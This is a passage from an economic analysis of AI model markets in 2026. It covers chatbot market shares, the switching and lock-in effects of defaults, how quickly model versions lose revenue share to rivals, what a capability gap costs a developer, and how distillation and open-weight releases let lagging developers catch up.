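Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), based on transactions at more than 50,000 businesses, shows that this didn't keep Anthropic out. Its share of paid AI customers rose from 16.7% to 30.6% in one quarter, while OpenAI's slipped from 36.8% to 35.2%. OpenAI lost far too little share for Anthropic's growth to have come mainly from taking over OpenAI's accounts. Again, new spending seems to move more easily than existing spending. However, Ramp counts customers rather than dollars, so a company that moved most of its budget to Claude but kept a small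 ChatGPT subscription would still count as OpenAI's customer.

Some of the lock-in is also to cloud companies. A business that already keeps its data with Amazon, Google or Microsoft can often add or change models under the same contract and security rules, but moving the data to another cloud is much harder. This gives the cloud companies bargaining power over AI developers without favouring any one model.

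### Phones and office software

A default AI assistant reaches people who never compare products. Google puts Gemini into Android, its search engine and its office software; Microsoft puts Copilot into Windows and Office; and Meta puts its assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram. Default placement could tip the market toward one company if the extra users brought in enough data and income to improve the product and pay for more placements.

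Web search shows how valuable being the default can be. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, mostly to be the default search engine in the Safari browser. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), the economists Allcott, Castillo and colleagues changed some users' default from Google to Bing, and many never changed it back. Yet when they made Google users choose an engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. Defaults seem to work more because people don't pay attention than because switching is difficult.

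The evidence on chatbots is mixed. Gemini's share of web visits rose from 5.6% in February 2025 to 28.6% in June 2026, and both Huang and Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) link its growth to Google's existing products. But Google also released much better models in that period. Gemini's share then fell for four straight months, even though Google still had Android.

Microsoft has had less success. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 17% of US adults ever use Copilot, nearly three times as many as use Claude. But Copilot's website gets only 0.7% of chatbot visits, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, which also reports that the number of Americans using the Microsoft 365 Copilot app fell by 31% in a year, while the number using Meta AI's app grew by 435%. These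 figures leave out most use of Copilot inside Windows and Office. Still, many people who have Copilot available at work evidently use other chatbots instead.

Defaults are also unlikely to produce a single winner, because several companies control them. Apple already offered ChatGPT through its assistant Siri when it announced in January 2026 that the next version of Siri would be based on Google's Gemini models. In September 2025, a US judge barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute Gemini.

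### Who has the customers?

Two app-data firms estimated in 2026 that ChatGPT had fallen below half of the market. In February, Fortune (2026) reported Apptopia's estimate that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market had dropped from 69.1% to 45.3% in about a year. In June, Sensor Tower (2026), where Huang works, published a broader measure called "True Audience" share, which covers unique users across mobile apps and the web. ChatGPT's share by this measure fell below 50% for the first time in March. Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* reported from Sensor Tower's data that it was 46.4% by the end of May. Other measures give very different results.

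| What the share measures | Date | ChatGPT or OpenAI | Gemini | Claude or Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, app and web | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | Nation Thailand |
| Web visits to seven chatbots | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | Momentic |
| Paid AI customers among businesses | Spring 2026 | 35.2% | not given | 30.6% | Ramp |

ChatGPT has its largest share when measured by sessions, the separate occasions on which someone opens an app or website. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that none of the other five chatbots counted reached 10% in September. ChatGPT's users spend about twice as long with it as Gemini's users do with Gemini, which helps explain why ChatGPT has 46% of users but 81% of sessions. Multiplying Sensor Tower's user shares by the minutes per user gives ChatGPT about 71% of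 the time people spend on the three largest chatbots.

ChatGPT's fall below half also doesn't mean that its users left. Its web visits fell only slightly, from 6.17 billion in October 2025 to 6.05 billion a year later, while visits to all seven chatbots rose from 8.43 billion to 10.68 billion, so the growth went to rivals. Some people added a second chatbot. Apptopia found that one in five AI users had several apps, according to Fortune. ChatGPT's share of web visits has recovered a little since its low of 53.7% in May.

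Anthropic's gains are much larger among businesses. Menlo Ventures estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models had risen from 12% to 40% in two years, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 27%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its estimates deserve some caution, but Ramp's customer counts and both companies' 2026 revenue also suggest that Anthropic has gained on OpenAI.

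### Could any of this tip the market?

Consumer chat comes closest to a winner-take-most market, at least in how people spend their time. Habit and a famous name probably explain ChatGPT's position better than network effects do. Yet Anthropic now earns more revenue than OpenAI, with a small fraction of the consumer audience.

The data feedback loop has more room to grow than the other mechanisms that could favour the largest supplier. AI agents that work for hours inside a company will encounter many unusual problems, as driver-assistance systems do, and a developer that could learn from all of these problems might build a lead that rivals couldn't copy. To make this possible, customers would have to share data that they now mostly keep to themselves.

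Lock-in is real but modest, and for now rapid market growth limits its effect. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue recently grew fivefold in a year. In a market growing that fast, last year's spending equals only a fifth of this year's, so even perfect lock-in would leave four-fifths open to competition. If growth slowed to 20% a year, last year's spending would equal 83% of this year's. A developer that is behind when that happens will find customers much harder to win than Anthropic did in 2026.

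## How much revenue does a developer lose when rivals release better models?

The winner-take-most argument assumes that customers follow the best model. Anthropic's growth in 2026 suggests that many do, but it doesn't show how much revenue a developer loses for a given gap in quality. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tried to measure this loss directly by reconstructing weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026 and matching them with benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

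### How quickly a model's share falls

The three researchers tracked individual model versions, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version's parameters don't change after release, so its answers stay as good as they were at launch. If it loses customers, the most likely reason is that they have found something better. For each version, the researchers multiplied the tokens it handled in a week by its posted price, then divided the result by all paid revenue on OpenRouter that week. They began measuring four weeks after launch to give customers time to adopt the new version.

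The main sample has 176 model versions, 62 of them frontier versions, meaning they ranked in the top tenth for capability when released. The median frontier version lost half of its revenue share in twelve weeks and three quarters in twenty. After a year, it had about 4% of its share left. GPT-4o, for example, reached 18% of paid revenue and then fell below 1% within a year of its launch. During GPT-4o's life, other developers released 74 models of similar or greater capability.

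Developers keep old model versions on sale long after those versions have earned most of their revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral typically serve a version for 16 months and announce its retirement after about 11. By then, its share has fallen to 2.5% of its peak, and it has earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on the platform.

A version therefore has little time to earn back its cost. Suppose 60 cents of each dollar of sales is left after serving costs, and the market grows about as fast as the largest developers' revenue. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, to break even, a version's annualized sales one month after launch must be nearly three times its development cost. A version that cost $1 billion to develop would need annualized sales of nearly $3 billion. Developers build several versions on one pre-trained model, so no single version has to cover the full cost. But a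 version that sells poorly in its first few months is unlikely to make up the shortfall later.

### Who takes the lost sales?

A model version can lose share to rivals or to its own developer's next model, and only losses to rivals hurt the developer. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues tracked the combined share of versions that were at least 26 weeks old and whose prices hadn't changed. They assumed that the appeal of these versions stayed constant, so any fall in their combined share had to come from other models' gains. They then looked at which models had gained.

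For 28 frontier versions that were still on sale a year after entry, newer versions from rivals accounted for 84% of the average loss, and newer versions from the same developer accounted for 14%. This calculation assumes, for example, that someone who leaves Claude 3.5 Sonnet is no more likely to choose the next Claude than an equally popular rival. Without that assumption, the developer's own newer versions accounted for 36% and rivals' for 79%. These add up to more than 100% because, in this version of the calculation, the old models also gained some appeal, which offset part of the loss. Other reasonable ways of doing the calculation put the rivals' share between about two thirds and nine tenths.

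Four fifths is probably too high an estimate of the market leader's loss. Demirer and colleagues found that new Claude Sonnet models mostly replaced older Sonnets and barely affected use of other developers' models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, but much of the business stayed with Anthropic.

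The timing of the losses is also weaker evidence than one might expect that rival releases cause them. A version's share fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, and by about 21% in the few four-week periods without one. Versions also didn't lose more when the new rival was more capable. Zhang and colleagues reply that comparable releases come more than once every two weeks, so their effects overlap. This is plausible, but it means that the evidence against rivals depends on the accounting method and isn't visible in sales charts around a particular launch.

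Customers seem to replace models deliberately. In records from 277 applications, use of older models declined as the same coding assistant or chat service moved to newer ones. Applications that relied on old models grew slightly faster than the rest, so the decline wasn't due to those applications shrinking. According to a16z's *State of AI*, an investor's summary of another OpenRouter study, users who change models for a breakthrough capability "do not switch back". Even if they never return to the old model, they may still leave the new one a few months later.

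### What a gap in capability costs

To turn these patterns into a price for falling behind, Zhang and colleagues estimated a logit model, a standard way to describe how people choose among products. Customers prefer models that are more capable and cheaper, but each also has tastes and needs that the data don't show, so they don't all pick the same one. If models A and B are otherwise alike, the ratio of their shares is

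s_A/s_B = e^(θ(k_A − k_B)) × (p_B/p_A)^λ.

Here k is capability, p is price, and θ and λ measure how strongly customers respond to each. The unit of capability is one standard deviation across all the models on sale. The frontier advances by about one standard deviation a year, so half a standard deviation is roughly six months of progress.

The researchers' main estimate of θ is 2.74. Since e^2.74 is about 15, a version with an advantage of one standard deviation over an otherwise identical rival has about 15 times the rival's share.

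Suppose two rivals charge the same price and split the market 50/50. If one falls half a standard deviation behind, the ratio of their market shares becomes e^1.37, or about 4 to 1, which is an 80/20 split. With a gap of a full standard deviation, the split is 94/6. If one of five equal rivals falls half a standard deviation behind, its share drops from 20% to about 6%, while the other four rise to 23.5% each. If it instead pulls ahead by the same amount, it gets about half the market.

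These are the shares after customers have had time to respond. On OpenRouter, half of the response takes about five and a half weeks, because companies have to test a new model on their own work before relying on it. If the laggard in the 80/20 case caught up after four weeks, the split would have reached only about 63/37. A developer therefore loses much less revenue from a brief gap than from one that lasts all year.

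The 95% confidence interval for θ runs from about 2.0 to 3.5, which gives splits from 73/27 to 85/15 for a gap of half a standard deviation. The estimate compares more and less capable versions from the same developer, which removes much of the effect of a famous name, but not the effect of differences in reliability or other qualities that benchmarks miss.

A more serious discrepancy is that the estimate of θ drops to 0.72 inside applications, where the data include only the ten most-used models. At that value, the same gap would produce a split of only 59/41. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to selection: a weak model gets into the top ten only if it has some other strength, so the data omit the weak models that lost nearly all their customers. That would bias the estimate downwards. Still, customers choosing among the three or four best models may care less about benchmark gaps than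 the 80/20 figure suggests.

The formula predicts that a version loses share faster in uses where customers care more about capability. In a separate test, it used values of θ from data up to May 2025 to predict how quickly later versions would lose share in twelve uses. The predictions were close on average, though individual uses differed. This makes 2.74 more credible as an average across the platform.

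The formula also treats every model as an equally close substitute for every other. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, divides models into open-weight and proprietary groups. It finds that when one product's price changed, demand shifted towards another about 15 times more strongly within a group than across groups. If that also holds for capability, OpenAI loses more to a better Claude model than to an equally good DeepSeek model, so the formula understates the first loss and overstates the second.

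### Can a laggard keep its customers by cutting prices?

The 80/20 split assumes equal prices, but a developer with a weaker model can charge less. How much this helps depends on λ, the least reliable number in the study.

Posted prices for closed models rarely change, so the data contain few natural experiments. Zhang and colleagues first tried to use DeepSeek's release of very cheap models in January 2025 as a shock to its rivals' relative prices. But when they applied the same method to 26 eight-week periods, they got similar answers whether or not prices had changed, because the method was picking up long-standing differences between cheap and expensive models. They also tried using the cost of serving models of similar size, which helped explain why one version was more expensive than another but not why a version's price changed.

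Their resulting estimate for λ was 0.69, which implies that a developer that raises its price by 1% loses less than 1% of its sales. A profit-seeking company would then keep raising its price, so the estimate is almost certainly too low. Better models tend to cost more, and if benchmarks miss some of what makes them better, customers will look less sensitive to price than they are. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, may have the same problem. It compares models and associates a 10% lower price with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Zhang and colleagues inferred a λ of 1.4 to 1.9 from developers' profit margins.

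Discounts by OpenAI and OpenRouter in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest new model, by about 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20%, amid growing pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models. OpenRouter customers got a further 50% off, which brought their total discounts to 90% and 60%. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and use of Terra 5.6-fold. Use of OpenAI's top model, Sol, which launched on the same day as the other two but stayed at full price, rose only 1.1-fold. About three quarters of the share that Luna and Terra gained came from other developers.

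At those discounts, customers spent roughly 1.4 times as much on Luna as before and 2.2 times as much on Terra. This implies a λ of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra, both well above 0.69. The models were less than three weeks old when the sale began, so some customers may only have been trying them out. About a third of the customers who used them during the sale were still using them in the six days after it ended.

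Even with a λ of 1.87, near the top of the range, price cuts are a poor substitute for a better model. A developer half a standard deviation behind would have to cut its price by 52% to get back to half of the market's tokens. If total use stayed the same, its revenue would rise only from 20% to 24% of what the whole market used to pay, but it would have to serve two and a half times as many tokens. If λ were 0.69, it would need an 86% cut and its revenue would fall. A low price brings in more revenue if it attracts new use, as Luna's seems to have done, but someone has to pay for the extra chips needed to serve that use.

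Such cuts may become more common. In August, OpenAI also cut Sol's price by 20% for input and a third for output, until at least November 21 (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026)). Over most of the period that Zhang and colleagues studied, old models instead stayed at the same price and lost their customers as new models offered more capability for the money. The price of a given level of capability fell by about 70% a year.

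### A smaller share of a larger market

A falling share doesn't always mean falling revenue. Paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. The median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than it had a month after launch, even though its share fell by more than 90%.

The 8% figure understates the potential loss. With a different definition of the frontier, the fall was 39%. OpenRouter also grew much faster than the developers did. In the data that Zhang and colleagues used, OpenAI's revenue was roughly tripling each year and Anthropic's was growing about 4.5-fold. In a market growing at those rates, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%. In a market that didn't grow, its revenue would fall by the same percentage as its market share. Growth has so far offset much of the revenue that developers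 lose by having an outdated model, but it won't do so indefinitely.

The loss also depends heavily on what customers use a model for.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Weeks for a frontier version to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 9 |
| Technology | 21.7% | 14 |
| Science | 10.3% | 15 |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 29 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 |
| Translation | 0.9% | no decline |

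A coding agent's mistake halfway through a long job can waste all the work that follows, so programmers have good reason to pay for a better model. A translation service may gain little from upgrading once its model is good enough. In 2026, model versions more than a year old handled 12% of translation tokens on OpenRouter but only 0.2% of programming tokens.

A developer behind the frontier can still sell in categories where share decays more slowly, such as translation and role-play, but these are not very lucrative. Programming, technology and science account for more than four fifths of the tokens, and share decays fastest there. According to Demirer and colleagues, translation customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens in late 2025, compared with $1.40 in search engine optimisation, the highest-priced category. Role-play is a larger market than translation, but many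 of its customers like small models that hobbyists have adapted, and these don't need a frontier developer.

### Customers who can't leave so easily

OpenRouter's customers switch unusually easily. The data doesn't include large companies with negotiated contracts or people who use the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini apps. Zhang and colleagues say their results apply to "contestable revenue", meaning revenue from buyers who can leave.

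They expect large companies to move more slowly because their switching costs are higher. When OpenAI makes a new model the default in ChatGPT, use of the old one can collapse in a day, but OpenAI keeps the users. A version's share may therefore fall even faster in a consumer app than on OpenRouter, without any loss to the developer.

The 80/20 split is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast for a whole company. Suppose two equal developers each get 40% of their revenue from customers like OpenRouter's and 60% from customers who won't switch this year. If one falls half a standard deviation behind, it loses 60% of its revenue from the first group, or 24% of its total revenue. That would hurt a company with large fixed costs, but it would still have 76% of its revenue. If the gap persists, though, more contracts come up for renewal each year, and the loss moves towards OpenRouter's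 60%.

### Does a lead pay for itself?

Under the same formula, a developer gains more market share by moving ahead than it loses by falling equally far behind. Zhang and colleagues consider three developers with 27% of the market each, with open-weight and minor models holding the other 19%. A developer that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead, or less than four months of progress, gains 19 points and reaches 46%, while one that falls behind by the same amount loses 13 points and drops to 14%. This gives developers a strong incentive to try to jump ahead instead of just keeping pace. In some of their simulations, a developer 0.3 standard deviations behind invested almost nothing, which would make leads grow by themselves.

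The researchers describe the market so far as a "persistent oligopoly without tipping", meaning that several developers keep competing and none takes nearly all the revenue. Anthropic had the largest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, but its share ranged from a third to two thirds, and the lead changed eleven times. Three developers each kept more than 5% of paid revenue throughout the last year of the data. Anthropic stayed ahead by releasing new models often, and its typical frontier release came a week after a rival's.

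Some of the profit a developer gains by taking the lead comes from its rivals. Economists call this business stealing, and it can lead companies to spend more on a race than the results are worth to society. But customers benefit from better models by more than they pay, and developers ignore that benefit when they decide how much to invest. Zhang and colleagues estimate that business stealing is 74% as large as the benefit customers don't pay for, and conclude that developers invest too little in better models.

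The figure comes from market shares alone. If s is one developer's share and s₀ is the share of the open-weight and minor models, the ratio is

(1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s) = (1 − 0.19 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27) = 0.74.

It is below 1 because a better model also wins customers from open-weight models. The researchers assume these are sold at cost, so nobody loses profit when those customers leave.

The result assumes that the logit formula is right, that developers set prices as the textbook model predicts, and that rivals don't change their plans in response. The researchers dropped the last assumption in a simulated race between two developers and again found too little investment, although the simulation had no stable outcome for some release costs. They count only developers' profits and customers' benefits, not accidents, misuse or other harms to outsiders, so the result can't show whether the race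 is too fast for safety.

### A developer is worth more than its latest model

The 96% annual loss applies to a model that never changes, but developers can replace their models. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a model version and what the developer carries over to the next one, including data, methods, infrastructure and pre-trained models. They use log points to measure how fast each loses value. A fall of x log points leaves a fraction e^(−x) of the original value, so a fall of 0.1 removes about 10% and a fall of 1 removes about 63%.

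A model version retains about 4% of its value after a year (a decline of about 3.2 in natural log units), while the capability that a developer carries forward retains 50% to 61% (a decline of 0.5 to 0.7). A rival's better model can therefore destroy most of the value of this year's product and still leave the developer with much of what it needs to build next year's.

The second rate is much less certain than the first. The researchers found 47 occasions on which a developer's own release clearly improved its position relative to the five leading developers. The average gain was 0.51 standard deviations, which shrank to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. With so few cases, the annual rate of decline could plausibly be as low as 0.2 log points or as high as 1.4. The extra revenue from these releases showed no measurable decline within a year, but that estimate is also imprecise.

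A developer keeps this value only if it continues to release models. By the same formula, a developer with 27% of the market that stopped releasing models would at first lose share at about 2.1 log points a year, a rate that would leave it with an eighth of its share after twelve months. If all the closed developers stopped at once, each would still lose about 41% of its share in a year to improving open-weight models.

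The shrinking leads are evidence against the first premise of the winner-take-most argument, that a developer ahead today will be further ahead in the next generation. But a developer that falls behind may not catch up quickly. In the same data, the jump from a single release fades, but over six months developers generally stayed about as far above or below the leading group's average as they had been.

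## Why can developers that are behind catch up?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no rival had a better model for about a year. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, several of them with models that anyone could download.

OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 in the meantime. Korinek and Vipra count seven updates, which also cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92%. In November 2024, the original GPT-4 scored 1186 on the leaderboard, and OpenAI's highest-ranked model scored 1340. Under the leaderboard's formula, the probability that users prefer a model with a lead of D points is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), or about 71% for this 154-point lead. So a developer that had only just matched the original GPT-4 was still well behind OpenAI.

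### Copying costs less than inventing

A leader runs many experiments that fail, and a follower can often skip them because it knows roughly what worked. Even knowing that a result is possible helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes after Roger Bannister first did. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes, and academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite having limited information about it. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several developers released their own within months. DeepSeek's, R1, may have taken a tenth as much computing to train as o1, though the amount used for o1 is a guess.

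Followers also learn from published papers, gossip and the people they hire. But leaders read the followers' papers too, and can usually pay researchers more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Shared knowledge helps leaders too, so it narrows the gap only if followers gain more from it.

Reaching a given level of capability also gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models from at most a year earlier. Training gets cheaper because newer chips do more calculations per dollar and better methods need fewer calculations.

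### Learning from the leader's answers

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A follower sends the leader's model a large number of questions, often through the ordinary API, and trains its own model to give similar answers. The follower gets worked solutions that would have cost far more to produce by trial and error.

DeepSeek used the outputs of its R1 model to train smaller models made by Alibaba. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, compared with 79.8% for R1. One with 1.5 billion parameters solved only 28.9%, so there is a limit to how much a small model can learn from a larger one's outputs.

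Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of output. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax and two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling its models. In a joint report with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) alleges that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts for distillation, and that much of China's apparent progress depends on it.

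The committees were arguing for penalties, and Epoch AI estimates a smaller benefit from distillation. It thinks distillation might let a follower use several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Followers still have to do their own large-scale training by trial and error to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

### From compute to months

A rough calculation can turn these savings into time. Suppose that developers' spending on compute triples each year, as it did historically, that a dollar buys a third more computing each year, and that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. The leader's effective compute then grows each year by a factor of

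g = 3 × 4/3 × 3 = 12.

If the leader has G times as much compute as the follower, and distillation makes the follower's compute go d times as far, the follower's lag in years is

ln(G/d)/ln g.

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and no distillation lags by 11 months. If distillation makes its compute go three times as far, the lag falls to just under 6 months. A developer with half the leader's compute and no distillation would be only about 3 months behind.

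The growth rates for chips and methods are assumptions, and the formula leaves out differences in talent and data. Still, it explains why a follower with far less compute can stay within a year of the leader. It also shows that the lag stays constant if both developers' compute grows at the same rate. The winner-take-most argument requires leads to grow by themselves, which happens only if G keeps rising or copying gets harder.

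### Measured lags

The newest measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is from December 3, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a closed model on public sale had matched or beaten each open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the measurement. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

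Other groups use different measures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models' skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) runs its own tests, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index.

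| Published | Who is behind whom | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Best open-weight model behind closed models | 3 months | Raschka |
| December 2026 | Best US open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) behind closed models | 6 months | Raschka |
| October 2026 | Open-weight behind closed, cyber skills | 6–7 months | Barry |
| September 2026 | Open-weight behind closed, task length | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
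| May 2026 | Open-weight behind closed | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind US models | 8 months | CAISI |
| October 2025 | Open-weight behind closed | 3 months | Epoch AI |

Chinese developers release most of the best open-weight models, so the two comparisons overlap. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

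How far behind a model appears to be depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 Pro about two months behind the best US models, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. On a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro solved 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can train for public tests, on purpose or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, likewise found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones.

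CAISI combines its tests with a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

It then finds the values that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times better. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. An eight-month lag can therefore matter a lot to someone with a hard task.

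Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, was almost level with the leaders on some tests and far behind on others. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that it was about 1.5 months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index and about 5 months behind on Epoch's. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20.

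It isn't clear whether lags are shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of each. Open-weight models took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, about half as long as in the era before, and 4.8 months in the current era of agents. But that last figure is the time they took to match Claude Opus 4.5. Matching OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored higher on the same tests, took 6 months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the average lag widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

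Both findings could be right. Followers may be copying each breakthrough faster while leaders also move on to the next one faster. In Cloutier and colleagues' data, the average time between major releases by the leading developers fell from 213 days in the first era to 51 in the third.

### How open-weight models limit prices

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can run the model without recovering the cost of training it. Competition among these companies pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. A developer that keeps its weights private can then charge more than this only for what its own model does better.

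The industry analyst Patience (2026) writes in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". Suppose an insurer can process its claims with an open-weight model for $10,000 a month, and a closed model would save it $30,000 a month in staff time spent correcting errors. The closed developer can charge up to $40,000 a month. If a new open-weight model at the same price halves the corrections, that limit falls to $25,000, even if the insurer never switches.

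*State of AI*, a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investor a16z, found that open-weight models reached about a third of tokens by late 2025, while closed models from outside China averaged 70% over the year. Chinese open-weight models rose from a weekly low of 1.2% to nearly 30% in some weeks. Use stayed high after the release weeks, so customers weren't only trying the models out. But OpenRouter makes its money from customers who use many models, and open-weight models have a smaller share of revenue than of tokens. If they cost a fifth as much per token as closed models, a third of the tokens would bring in only 9% of the revenue.

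The 2026 releases put more pressure on prices. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and ranked third on Artificial Analysis's main index at launch, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Mozilla found that an open-weight model scored within two points of Fable 5 on that index at 30% of the price. Meta released Muse Wonder, a closed frontier model, in October, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which runs on two Apple desktop computers. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either model, so it can give one away without hurting its main business.

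List prices can mislead, because some models use more tokens than others to do the same job. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. OpenAI was therefore already selling that level of capability at close to the open-weight price, though it could still charge much more for its best model.

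This limit on prices lasts only as long as somebody keeps giving away good models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and China's government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Nobody can recall weights that are already public, but as those models aged, they would put less pressure on the price of the newest closed ones.

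### What could make lags longer

Leaders can keep their best models to themselves, which stops rivals from distilling them. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026. The company gave it to selected customers in April and put the closely related Fable 5 on general sale on June 9. A rival that matched Fable 5 six months after that release would be more than nine months behind what Anthropic had in-house. Such delays aren't new, though. OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training.

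In the formula above, completely blocking distillation would lengthen the lag of a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute from 6 months to 11. Keeping methods secret would have a smaller effect, adding a little under three months to the lag if the follower learned of each improvement six months late. Leaders would struggle to block distillation completely while selling their models to millions of people, because a follower can spread its questions over many accounts.

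A wider gap in compute would have a larger effect. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the developer of the GLM models) combined. If a tenfold gap became thirtyfold, the follower's lag would again grow from 6 months to 11, even with distillation. US export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, though some rent chips abroad or smuggle them in. Epoch AI thinks the US–China gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about later, when China may make more of its own advanced chips.

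Experiments are also becoming more expensive. Some methods work only at large scale, so developers have to test them at that scale, and a follower with few chips can run fewer such tests. Copying doesn't remove the need for experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on them than on their final training runs. Even a developer that knew exactly what to do might need three months for a new training run, while its rivals kept improving their own models. Leaders may get further ahead if their own AI can speed up their research.

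### Last year's frontier and today's

Nearly all these measurements give the time since the leader reached the follower's present level. The follower will need the same amount of time to reach the leader's present level only if both improve at the same rate. scaling01 estimated in July that Anthropic's score on Epoch's index was rising by 18.1 points a year, excluding Mythos Preview, and Moonshot's by 13.8. At those rates, a follower that is 8 points behind is at the level the leader reached 5.3 months ago, but needs 7 months to reach the leader's present level. The leader also keeps improving, so after a year the gap is more than 12 points.

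These trend lines are based on few models, and Moonshot has since done somewhat better than scaling01's central forecast, which was that it would match Mythos Preview in late December. In early November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index. scaling01 had rated Fable 5 almost as highly as Mythos Preview. Raschka's index may favor open-weight models more than Epoch's does. By December 3, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 368, 31 points above Kimi.

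Matching last year's best model is worth most where that model was already good enough, as in much translation work. Elsewhere, the newsletter Interconnects argues, "the best closed models keep unlocking even more valuable tasks", so followers are always catching up. The formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to OpenRouter sales gives a rough estimate of how much a lag reduces sales. If two rivals charged equal prices, a follower that stayed four months behind would get about 29% of sales, and one that stayed eight months behind would get about 14%. The follower would earn much less in each generation, even though it would eventually reach every level of capability that the leader had reached.

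## What has happened to developers that fell behind?

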